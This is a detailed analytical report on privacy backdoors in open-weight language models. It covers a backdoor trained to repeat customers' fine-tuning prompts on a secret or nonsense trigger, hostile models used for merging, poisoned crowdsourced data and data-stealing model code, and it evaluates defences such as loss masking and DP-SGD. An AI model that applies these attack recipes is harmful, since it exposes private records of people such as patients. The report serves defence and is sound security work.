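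These results are encouraging for victims who start from an untampered base model, but neither study tested a tampered one. Audits that started from random weights also looked reassuring until researchers chose the weights to make the target stand out. A low attack score at ε = 10 or 20 reflects the particular attack and model, because the guarantee permits much higher scores.

Attack results at the same ε can also differ a great deal. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Pythia on computer code with ε = 8. At equal perplexity, an attack had an AUC of 0.60 against LoRA and 0.83 against full fine-tuning. LoRA did better in this benchmark, whereas Du and colleagues found that full fine-tuning gave the best balance of privacy and quality. LoRA did well among the parameter-efficient methods in both studies.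 Du and colleagues advise against private prefix-tuning, which trains only a few added vectors, because it badly damaged the model.

The computing cost is manageable for small models. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff*, each private LoRA run took about 24 hours on a single A100.

### Repeated records and missing noise

The guarantee weakens for a phone number that appears in several records, as it does for groups and aggregates. At ε = 1, a number that appears in four records gets only the protection that a single record would get at ε = 4.

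Du and colleagues planted a secret code in about 90 of their 36,718 training samples. DP-SGD greatly reduced the model's memorization of the code, even at ε = 50, but the privacy guarantee provides no useful bound for a secret repeated that many times. A data holder can't count on the same result when an attacker has designed the base model to memorize such codes.

The victim also needs a trusted implementation of DP-SGD. Malicious code can turn off the noise, and code written in good faith can still contain mistakes. Nasr and colleagues' 2023 audits found errors in private training code that earlier audits had missed.

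## Backdoored language models that repeat their fine-tuning prompts, 2025 and 2026

The poisoned checkpoints of 2024 mostly helped attackers test whether records they already had were in the training data. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor that doesn't require the attacker to have any records. The publisher of a chat model trains it to answer a secret instruction by repeating a user's prompt from its training data. A customer then fine-tunes the model on private conversations and puts it online. When the publisher sends the secret instruction, the model returns prompts from those conversations.

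The attack targets prompts rather than responses because anyone can get a response by asking the model. Good prompts are expensive to collect, and those from real users can contain personal details. Li and colleagues cite Canadian regulators, who found that conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained sensitive information despite filtering and human review.

### Training a model to repeat prompts

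The attacker starts with an ordinary set of prompts and responses, in this study 5,000 examples from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They turn the prompts into extra training examples. In each one, the instruction is to give a user prompt from the training data that begins with a certain word, such as "What", and the correct answer is the original prompt. The attacker trains the model on both sets together so that it stays useful.

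Another 400 examples specify words that don't begin any of the attacker's prompts. The correct answer is an apology saying the model saw no such prompt, which teaches the model not to invent one.

A second version of the attack adds reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training favours the ones with higher scores. If no prompt begins with the given word, the apology scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Otherwise the score is

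match ratio = 2 × |p| / (|x| + |r|)

Here r is the model's answer, x is the training prompt that shares the longest opening with r, p is that shared opening, and the bars count tokens. If the prompt has 12 tokens, the answer has 8 and the first 5 match, the score is 2 × 5 / (12 + 8) = 0.5. An exact copy scores 1. Matching tokens after the first difference do not raise the score.

This training uses none of the customer's data, so the attack works only if the model's tendency to repeat training prompts carries over to later prompts.

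### Opening words and invented prompts

The attacker doesn't know how the customer's prompts begin, but people start prompts in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues counted only 797 different opening words in 50,000 examples from Alpaca, another public dataset. The attacker can therefore try words from a public list of common opening words and collect 2,000 answers for each one that seems to be in use.

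To decide whether a word is in use, the attacker samples some answers and computes

score = 0.6 × (share of answers that are not the apology) + 0.4 × (share taken up by the most repeated answer)

The attacker keeps the word if the score is above 0.6. With these numbers, that happens when the most repeated answer is more than 1.5 times as common as the apology. Repetition is a useful sign because a model tends to produce memorized text repeatedly.

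In a test with equal numbers of real and false opening words, this rule was right 79% of the time for one backdoored model and 55% for the same model without the backdoor. For the most common words, it was usually right more than 90% of the time.

The rule filters out opening words but doesn't check individual prompts, so an invented prompt that begins with "What" gets through if some of the customer's prompts begin with "What". Unlike Li and colleagues' malicious model code, this attack attaches no check value to what it steals, so the attacker can't be sure which prompts are real.

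### How much the attack recovered

The researchers tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The victim fine-tuned each one for five passes over 5,000 examples from either Dolly (a set of general instructions) or a set that mixes financial questions with general ones. Almost none of the prompts in these examples were in the attacker's data.

The table shows the results for the version without reinforcement learning. The researchers gave each model a real opening word, collected ten answers and computed the match ratio for each. Each cell lists the result for the model without the backdoor first, then the result for the backdoored model.

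| Model | Dolly, average answer | Dolly, best of ten | Finance, average answer | Finance, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 12% → 25% | 24% → 49% | 9% → 20% | 19% → 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 13% → 30% | 27% → 64% | 19% → 41% | 32% → 72% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 14% → 43% | 30% → 82% | 20% → 38% | 29% → 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 19% → 49% | 33% → 81% | 24% → 48% | 38% → 77% |

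Reinforcement learning raised the average for the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 38% to 43% on the finance data but lowered it from 43% to 39% on Dolly.

When the attacker had to guess the opening words, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 prompts word for word. This is recall, the share of the victim's prompts that appear somewhere in the attacker's collection. Precision, the reliability of each answer, was much lower. In one test with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 15,000 answers contained 39.6% of the Dolly prompts, or about 1,980, so at least 13,000 answers were repeats or inexact. Without the backdoor, the recovered share was 5.0% in one of the paper's tables and 9.1% in another.

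The highest figure, 94.9%, comes from the 32-billion-parameter model and assumes that the attacker knows every opening word and how many prompts begin with it. The attacker also collected 200 answers for each prompt in the dataset, a million in total. Even the smallest version of the more realistic attack takes up to 100,000 answers, from 50 opening words. Limiting or monitoring queries would make either attack much harder.

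The test with guessed words is also easier than it sounds, because the researchers built their public word list from three datasets, including Dolly, which also supplied the victim's data. The 30 most common words from the other two datasets begin only 63.6% of the Dolly prompts and 44.3% of the finance prompts, so an attacker who used just those words could recover no more than those shares.

The backdoor is hard to notice in ordinary use. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most one percentage point, and scores on an instruction-following test rose.

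### Why the model repeats the customer's prompts

The attack depends on a detail of fine-tuning. A training example for a chatbot consists of a prompt followed by a response, and the basic loss is

loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

The sum can cover the whole example or only the response. If it includes the prompt, the model learns to predict what users write and memorizes some of it. Leaving the prompt out is called masking. Sebastian Raschka explains that the model still reads a masked prompt but isn't trained to produce it.

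A chat model can memorize its fine-tuning prompts without exposing them. It marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, and outsiders normally see only what it writes as the assistant. With the backdoor, the secret instruction makes the model write, as the assistant, what it has learned to expect from users.

The preprint *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with prompts that begin with "Please". When the fine-tuned model continued such a prompt as the user, the next word was "give" 30% of the time and "provide" 16%. A backdoored model given the secret instruction wrote "give" 32% of the time and "provide" 17%, compared with 42% and 6% without the backdoor. The KL divergence between the user's and the assistant's word choices, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

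The backdoor makes the model output whatever it currently predicts users will write. Fine-tuning on the customer's data changes those predictions, which is why the stolen prompts are the customer's and not the attacker's.

### Whether training software still includes prompts

Masking the prompts stopped the attack. On Dolly, the average match ratio for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, lower than for a model with no backdoor and no masking. Zhang and colleagues tested this on only one model and dataset, but the result fits their explanation of how the attack works. Masking doesn't protect the responses, and a response that quotes its prompt could still reveal part of that prompt.

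The paper describes loss on prompts as the default in several training libraries, including version 0.15.1 of Hugging Face's TRL. In TRL 1.12, the default now depends on how the developer stores the data, according to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation. If prompts and responses are in separate fields, the library masks the prompts. If each conversation is a single list of messages, a common format for chat data, the library computes the loss on every message unless the developer turns on `assistant_only_loss`. The *TRL documentation* for version 0.20 already described masking as the default for separate fields.

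Other libraries have more cautious defaults. An older version of PyTorch's torchtune leaves prompts out of the loss by default when they are in a separate column, and so do the default settings in LLaMA-Factory's *data_args.py*. Developers can therefore be exposed or protected by a setting they never chose, though they can check it in a few minutes.

### Other defences

Several common choices that weaken membership-inference backdoors had little effect on this one. The table gives average match ratios on Dolly.

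| Victim's choice | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 29.8% | 43.3% |
| LoRA | 30.6% | 40.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, then 8-bit quantisation | 30.2% | 46.3% |
| 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests added | 33.9% | 39.8% |

LoRA had cut the success of Wen and colleagues' attack by more than half. The results may differ because their attack depends on small differences in loss between members and non-members, while this one only needs the model to learn to imitate the customer's prompts. The refusal examples made the Llama model decline the secret instruction more often, but collecting extra answers and discarding the refusals offset this.

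A suspicious customer might check for a backdoor by asking the fine-tuned model to repeat its training prompts and comparing the answers with their own data. This works if the attacker used a natural instruction. A differently worded request recovered 26.7% of the prompts from a backdoored model, compared with 4.6% from a clean one. The attacker can avoid detection by training the model on a nonsense phrase instead. With "abc ijk xyz" as the secret instruction, the attack recovered 35.9% of the prompts, while the natural request recovered 6.2%.

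Training for longer made the leak worse. In a run of ten passes over Dolly with the 7-billion-parameter model, the average match ratio rose as follows:

| Passes over the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average match ratio | 10.5% | 11.8% | 18.1% | 44.2% | 62.9% |

The figure at five passes is higher than the 29.8% in the main test, perhaps because the learning rate falls more slowly in a longer run. Zhang and colleagues use this experiment to show that extra fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor. It also suggests an easy precaution that they don't discuss, which is to stop fine-tuning early, since the backdoored model leaked less after one or two passes than a clean model did after five. Stopping early may reduce quality somewhat, but many passes over a small dataset often bring little benefit.

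Differential privacy blocked the attack but ruined the model. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on MATH, a set of mathematics problems:

| Training | Accuracy on new problems | Average match ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 14.0% | 50.9% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 100 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 4 | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Other researchers have fine-tuned language models with differential privacy and lost much less performance, so the settings may partly explain the large loss here. The private models also learned too little to be a good test of how well differential privacy would protect a useful model.

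The first row shows that the attack can recover mathematics problems when the attacker trained the backdoor on general instructions. The paper's separate table on this point is unreliable because its MATH figures are identical, to the decimal, to the finance figures for the same two models, which looks like a copying error.

### Later work on the same attack

Two 2026 studies compared this backdoor with their own attacks, and both found it weaker in their settings. In Li and colleagues' tests, the backdoor was the weight-only attack, and it recovered none of the planted passwords and card numbers. It works better on ordinary sentences, which a model can partly reconstruct from its general knowledge of language.

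In the other study, the base model is honest. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, consider a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on conversations contributed by the public. The attacker contributes a few, in pairs:

1. An ordinary question with its answer.
2. A request such as "Please provide a question about" some topic, with the same question as the answer.

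The second conversation replaces the secret instruction by teaching the model to produce questions from the training data on request. The attacker names a topic instead of an opening word because "linear algebra, matrices" should narrow the possibilities more than "What" does. After the company releases the model, the attacker requests questions on roughly 400 topics and concentrates on the topics whose questions are hardest for another language model to predict. Unpredictable questions are more likely to come from the private data.

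With 50 poisoned examples among about 5,000 honest ones, the share of other people's questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% for a Qwen model on mathematics problems. For a Llama model on mathematics and coding problems, it rose from 1.90% to 5.85%. The best data filter tested had an F1 score of only 0.378 and missed most of the poisoned examples. This is unsurprising, since the poisoned examples look like ordinary requests for a practice question.

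Furukawa and Oprea report that their attack did better than the backdoor of Zhang and colleagues, in which the attacker controls the whole base model. If so, that backdoor presumably recovered far less in their comparison than the 76.3% in the original paper. The victim in the comparison trained for three passes instead of five, and on specialised problems instead of mostly general instructions. The 76.3% is probably best read as what can happen to a small set of everyday prompts after heavy training.

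### Merging a private model with a hostile one

A company can also bring in a hostile model after it has finished fine-tuning. Model merging combines the weights of several models that share a base model, so that the result has the skills of each without further training:

merged weights = base weights + Σ λᵢ × (weights of model i − base weights)

With two models and both values of λ set to 0.5, this is simply the average of the two. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs*, study a victim who has a model fine-tuned on private text, wants it to be better at mathematics, and merges it with a mathematics model from a public hub. The attacker has prepared the mathematics model as follows:

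1. The attacker fine-tunes a model on private text of their own, so that it memorizes some personal details.
2. They train it to fill in names, dates and other details that they have masked in that text. The model first writes out the whole passage from memory and then gives the missing details, which improves its success rate.
3. They train it on mathematics problems to make it look like an ordinary specialist model, while continuing some of the training from step 2 so that it doesn't forget.

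The merged model combines the secrets that the victim's model memorized with the attacker's training in how to output them. Unlike in neural phishing, the victim's model memorizes the secrets before the attacker gets involved.

Guo and colleagues mostly compare the phishing instruction's success rate before and after merging. On the Enron emails, the rate for a Llama model rose from 3.3% to 27.4%. That comparison makes the attack look more effective than it is, because the victim's original model had not been trained to follow the instruction. An attacker could have done better on that model by giving it the start of a passage and letting it continue. The table therefore compares the best of three attacks on the unmerged model with the phishing instruction on the merged one, before the attacker adds the disguise. The figures are percentages of masked details recovered.

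| Model | Enron emails | European human-rights judgments | AI4Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 17.4 → 27.4 | 10.6 → 14.9 | 3.1 → 5.0 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 20.3 → 32.0 | 15.3 → 17.1 | 7.5 → 7.6 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 11.0 → 20.3 | 8.6 → 11.3 | 4.1 → 4.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 12.2 → 23.4 | 7.4 → 11.6 | 4.1 → 4.7 |

The increase is clear on Enron and small elsewhere. Even on Enron, part of it may not come from the victim's data. The victim and attacker each got half of every dataset, so the attacker's half probably mentions many of the same people and places. A hostile model trained on that half could fill in some of the blanks from its own training data, and the main comparison doesn't show how well that model does alone. Some details are also easy to guess. Locations were the most exposed type in the emails and court judgments, and gender was the most exposed in AI4Privacy.

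A second version of the hostile model answers whether a given text was in the victim's training data. The merged model's answers had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80 for Llama and Gemma, but only 0.56 to 0.63 for Phi and Qwen. Standard attacks that use the model's output probabilities reached 0.73 to 0.78 on the unmerged models, so merging mainly helps an attacker who sees only the model's text output.

The disguise worked well. A private Llama model merged with the disguised model solved 44.8% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 50.3% after merging with a benign specialist model. It also leaked almost as many personal details as it did when the attack was not disguised. TIES, a more sophisticated merging method that discards small and conflicting weight changes, preserved the attack best.

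This attack requires much more information than the prompt-repeating attack. The attacker must already have the victim's text with only the sensitive details missing, as well as similar private text for training. The victim must also choose the hostile model, and the two models must have the same architecture. Guo and colleagues tested no defences. They suggest that pruning could remove the part of the weights that responds to phishing instructions, but the victim would first have to find it.

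## Safeguards for fine-tuning private data on an untrusted base model

Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that malware scans and safer file formats don't protect against a privacy backdoor, because the backdoor is in the model's weights, which users rarely inspect and can't interpret. Those safeguards were built for malware, which for years was the main worry about downloaded models. Pickle, a common Python format for saved models, can run code when someone opens the file, so hubs began scanning uploads and many developers moved to formats such as safetensors, which store only the weights.

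Official advice has since moved towards checking who made a model and how. In May 2025, the NSA (2025), the FBI and other agencies issued guidance on training data, including where it comes from and whether anyone has poisoned it. That October, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and agencies from seven other countries published guidance on the whole AI supply chain, which they updated in March 2026. They recommend trusted providers, models with documented training data, and a register of the exact versions an organisation has tested and approved. The US cybersecurity agency CISA went further in a July 2026 guide for federal agencies. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), an agency that can't see how a model was trained should treat it as proprietary software with incomplete provenance, even if its licence is open source.

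This advice still does not properly cover privacy backdoors. The Australian guidance treats poisoned models and leaked training data as separate risks, and describes a poisoned model as one that performs badly, is biased or misbehaves when triggered. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to covering them. Its index lists backdoor poisoning among the privacy attacks on generative models, but not among those on predictive models such as classifiers. An organisation could follow the guidance carefully, test a downloaded model for accuracy and odd behaviour, and never check whether it leaks training data.

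### Checksums and signatures

A checksum is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a user can tell whether a copy matches the original. Wen and colleagues suggested in 2024 that model makers publish checksums and users insist on them, to make it harder in the short term to pass off altered re-uploads. The user has to get the checksum from the maker, because an attacker who uploads an altered copy can post a matching checksum with it.

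A digital signature also ties the fingerprint to an identity. The maker signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced free software from the Open Source Security Foundation that does this for models of any size or format. Its developers, who work at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, want makers to sign models during training and users to check the signature every time they use a model, including when they build another model from it. A hospital would therefore check the signature just before fine-tuning.

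The user still has to know whose signature to expect. With Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* method, for example, the user enters the signer's claimed identity and the login service that vouches for it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, describe three routes by which a malicious model reaches users. They were writing about code, but altered weights can travel the same way:

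- An attacker copies a good model, changes it and uploads it as an improved version. The attacker can sign this copy too, so the signature helps only a user who insists on the original maker's name.
- An attacker takes over the maker's account. A signature exposes the switch unless the attacker has also got hold of the signing key or login.
- An attacker changes the files on their way to the user or in a local cache. A fresh check before each use catches this.

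Checksums and signatures don't protect against a dishonest maker, who can sign a backdoored model like any other. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that they verify a file only against its source. It also suggests reproducible builds, in which the maker releases the components and instructions so that users can build the model themselves and compare the results. This could in principle expose a dishonest maker, but users would have to repeat the pretraining, and an organisation that could afford to do that for a large model would have little reason to download one.

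Signing is still spreading, and HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is adopting the standard. The standard's developers plan to extend signatures to datasets and other training records, which the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also discusses. Signed records would make it harder for a model's maker to change its account of the training later, but users would still have to trust that account.

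Converted copies are a more common problem. Siddiq and colleagues link surges of new repositories in 2025 to major releases such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, which other people then compressed, adapted and re-uploaded. A compressed copy has different weights, so the maker's checksum can't verify it, and the user also has to trust whoever converted it. It is safer to download the original, check it and compress it in-house.

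### Code that comes with a model

The Australian guidance recommends file formats that can't run code, and notes that they rarely have significant drawbacks. These formats block malicious code hidden in the weights file, but not in the separate program files that some models need because standard software doesn't include their design. Those files run only if the user turns on a setting that allows them, and they then have the same privileges as any other program the user starts.

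Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of the 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. This share understates the problem, because nearly half of the leading text-generation models require custom code, according to Li and colleagues.

Scanning is a poor substitute for refusing such code. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners of the kind that Hugging Face uses, and none found anything in the code that runs when a model loads. The scanners mostly examine saved model files. A general code checker flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings concerned one low-severity programming habit. Malicious code can also look legitimate. Li and colleagues wrote code that steals secrets, and four scanners raised no alerts about it. The AI models they used to review the code classified it as unconventional engineering.

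The simplest policy is to choose a model that a well-maintained library supports without extra code. An organisation that can't do this could have a specialist trace what the code does with the training data, or watch for unusual weight updates in each layer. Li and colleagues suggest that either check might expose their attack, but they tested neither.

### Inspecting the weights

Hand-built attacks leave recognisable structure in the weights. The neurons in NeuroImprint, the federated-learning attack, have identical weights, and Feng and Tramèr's data traps depend on some very large weights, which would presumably stand out. A checkpoint poisoned through ordinary further training has no such structure. Comparing it with the original would show that its weights had changed, but this is also true of every legitimate fine-tuned model.

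Testing the base model's quality helps a little. Wen and colleagues found that their poisoned image model leaked less when it kept more of its accuracy, so a user who tests accuracy forces the attacker to accept a weaker attack. This doesn't carry over to their language models, which poisoning did not necessarily make worse.

Testing the base model's behaviour reveals a backdoor only if the tester can guess what to ask. A nonsense phrase was enough to hide the prompt-repeating backdoor from a tester who asked for training prompts in plain English. In an appendix to *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, the researchers argue that older backdoor defences don't fit this attack either. Some look for strange words in training examples, but here the trigger is a separate instruction that only the attacker sends. Others make the model unlearn the trigger, but the defender has to know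 the trigger first. A third group blends the suspect model with a clean one that had the same training, but the customer doesn't have a clean one. The researchers didn't run these defences, but their arguments follow fairly directly from how the attack works.

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. For certain simple models, even reading all the weights doesn't help. Nobody should therefore expect a scanner that can certify any model as clean. However, these backdoors change a model's answers and don't leak its data, so the proof is only weak evidence of how well any particular privacy backdoor can be hidden.

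### Settings the victim controls

The victim controls the fine-tuning data and the training method, even if a stranger has tampered with the weights. Removing names, numbers and addresses from the data helps against every attack, though some of these details can be missed. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 inspection by South Korea's privacy regulator that found national ID and payment-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers. Deduplicating the data can also help.

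Computing the loss only on answers is the easiest targeted defence, and it stopped the prompt-repeating backdoor in the only test of it. Putting a random word in front of every private prompt probably wouldn't help. The word is meant to stop the attacker from guessing how the prompts begin, but a version of the backdoor that doesn't use opening words recovered 41.3% of the prompts, compared with 39.6% for the standard version.

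Training fewer weights gives uneven protection. LoRA weakened the membership-inference checkpoints but hardly affected the prompt-repeating backdoor or the malicious code. Training only the last layer is more restrictive, but most of the attacker's advantage survived when Wen and colleagues tried it with CLIP on ImageNet. Their attack found 32.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 50.3% after full fine-tuning and 2.4% for an untampered checkpoint with only its last layer trained.

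Differentially private training with a small ε is the only measure here that guarantees protection whatever the attacker did to the weights. The Australian guidance groups differential privacy with anonymisation and warns that such methods do not prevent extraction attacks. This warning is fair for anonymised data but too pessimistic for DP-SGD, which stopped several of these attacks in tests. DP-SGD does lower quality, and it took about 1.5 times the memory and time in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who developed the prompt-repeating backdoor.

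### Testing for leaks before release

Before release, an organisation can measure leakage with canaries. It might write 1,000 invented records that resemble the real ones, add a random 500 to the training data and keep the other 500 out. After fine-tuning, it ranks the records by the model's loss, adjusted for the loss before fine-tuning, and sets the cut-off so that five held-out records fall below it, a 1% false-positive rate. If the model leaks nothing, about five planted records should fall below it too. If 150 do, an outsider could identify 30% of such records.

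A high leakage figure doesn't prove tampering, because untampered models also leak. The organisation can repeat the test with a base model from another maker, using the same data and settings. A large difference would be a good reason to drop the leakier model, whatever the cause. The organisation can then train the final version without the canaries.

The test covers only leaks that the organisation knows how to trigger. It should detect a checkpoint like the one Wen and colleagues built, which makes all similar records easier to identify, but it would probably miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase.

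Release decisions matter as much as training. Keeping the weights private blocks most data traps, and returning only text makes membership inference harder. Neither affects the prompt-repeating backdoor, which needs only text output. Hiding the identity of the base model also gives little protection. Zhang and colleagues added 50 training examples that taught their model to answer one meaningless word with another. After a customer had fine-tuned the model, the Qwen version still gave the planted answer 99 times out of 100 and the Llama version 81 times. An attacker could send that word to public chatbots to find those built on the backdoored model.

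### A hospital's choices

Suppose a hospital wants a model that drafts discharge summaries from doctors' notes. The hospital has 20,000 past examples and plans to let partner clinics use the model through a website.

The organization doing the fine-tuning starts with the original weights from an established maker, checks their signature, and loads them with library code it already trusts. This excludes altered re-uploads and malicious model code. The remaining danger is that the maker is dishonest, has a dishonest employee, or was attacked before it signed the weights.

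The hospital then removes identifying details and duplicates from the notes and summaries. It computes the loss only on the summaries, so the model never learns to write the doctors' notes, but it still learns to write the diagnoses in the summaries. A model that only assigned billing codes would be much safer because its output would contain little text to steal, though someone might still be able to tell whose notes it had trained on.

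The hospital then fine-tunes the model with LoRA for one or two passes over the data, tries DP-SGD to see how much it lowers quality, and runs the canary test. If the summaries remain good enough at a small ε, the hospital should use the DP-SGD version. Otherwise, it has to rely on limiting who can access the model.

The clinics log in, receive only text, and can send up to 200 requests a day per account. The smallest realistic version of the prompt-repeating attack takes up to 100,000 answers, which would take one account up to 500 days. The secret-stealing code needed about 880 queries for the largest set of secrets, which would take less than five days, so refusing downloaded code matters more against that attack than any cap on requests. The login, the cap and the text-only answers would stop protecting the hospital if it published the weights. Unless it used DP-SGD at a small ε, the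 hospital would do better to keep the weights private.

The table shows how strong the evidence is for each measure. "Tested" means researchers tried the measure against that kind of attack, "argued" means the entry is based on reasoning about how the attack works, and "untested" means neither the experiments nor the reasoning settles whether the measure works.

| Measure | Malicious model code | Data traps | Membership-inference checkpoints | Prompt-repeating backdoor |
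|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the maker's signature | Argued: stops altered copies only | Argued: stops altered copies only | Argued: stops altered copies only | Argued: stops altered copies only |
| Refusing downloaded code | Argued: stops it | Argued: no effect | Argued: no effect | Argued: no effect |
| Scanning code | Tested: missed it | Argued: no effect | Argued: no effect | Argued: no effect |
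| Searching for a hidden trigger | Tested: found nothing | Argued: no effect | Argued: no effect | Tested: misses a nonsense phrase |
| Loss on answers only | Untested | Untested | Untested | Tested: stops it |
| Deduplication | Argued: no effect | Untested | Tested: weakens it | Untested |
| LoRA | Tested: no effect | Argued: stops the original traps | Tested: weakens it | Tested: little effect |
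| DP-SGD | Tested: stops it, but the code could turn it off | Argued: stops extraction | Tested on one attack: stops it | Tested: stops it, at a high cost in quality |
| Keeping the weights private | Tested: no effect | Argued: stops most extraction | Tested: no effect | Tested: no effect |
| Returning only text | Tested: no effect | Untested | Partly tested: weakens it | Tested: no effect |
| Limiting queries | Argued: slows it | Argued: slows it | Argued: little effect | Argued: slows it |
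| Canary test before release | Argued: misses it | Argued: misses it | Argued: can reveal it | Argued: misses it |

If the base model's maker is the attacker, a signature doesn't help, and DP-SGD is the only measure with some benefit in every column of the table. It is also the most demanding. The others all leave gaps, so a hospital that doesn't use DP-SGD needs several of them.

### How urgent the threat is

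People upload malicious models. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier research on pickle files that gave attackers remote control of a computer or stole login details. The Australian Signals Directorate cites 2025 research in which malicious files repeatedly got past model hubs' security checks. These attacks ran malicious code when someone loaded the file. The directorate also reports that attackers already poison training data and that several organisations have fallen victim, but it describes no case in which the aim was to leak private records.

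These reports therefore don't show whether anyone has used a privacy backdoor against a real victim, and they would be unlikely to, because the theft looks like normal use of a public service. Unlike a stolen password, which eventually shows up in someone's logs, a patient's record that a chatbot reveals to one user may never be discovered.

The argument for urgency is that these attacks require little data or computing power. Wen and colleagues poisoned their small language model in 3,000 training steps of 16 texts each. Zhang and colleagues trained their backdoors on fewer than 10,000 examples and ran all their experiments, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, with four A100 processors. Uploading a poisoned model is free. Hugging Face gains thousands of models a day, too many to review by hand, and Li and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one organisation to choose the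 poisoned model.

One reason for less concern is that the attack depends on several conditions. The victim has to choose the attacker's model from among millions, fine-tune it on data worth stealing, use settings under which the attack still works, and then give outsiders access to the result. Many organisations use models from a few well-known makers, which have a lot to lose if they are caught tampering with them. An attacker who wants a particular hospital's records would often find it easier to break into the hospital's computers.

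Both views seem right, but for different organisations. A hospital that gets its weights directly from an established maker and keeps the fine-tuned model in-house faces little risk from these attacks. A company that fine-tunes a model uploaded by a stranger on customer conversations, then opens the result to the public, meets nearly all the conditions these attacks need. Checking a signature, refusing downloaded code and leaving prompts out of the loss take so little effort that neither organisation has a good reason to wait for the first confirmed theft. Whether to use DP-SGD is a harder decision, which should depend mainly on who can query the model.
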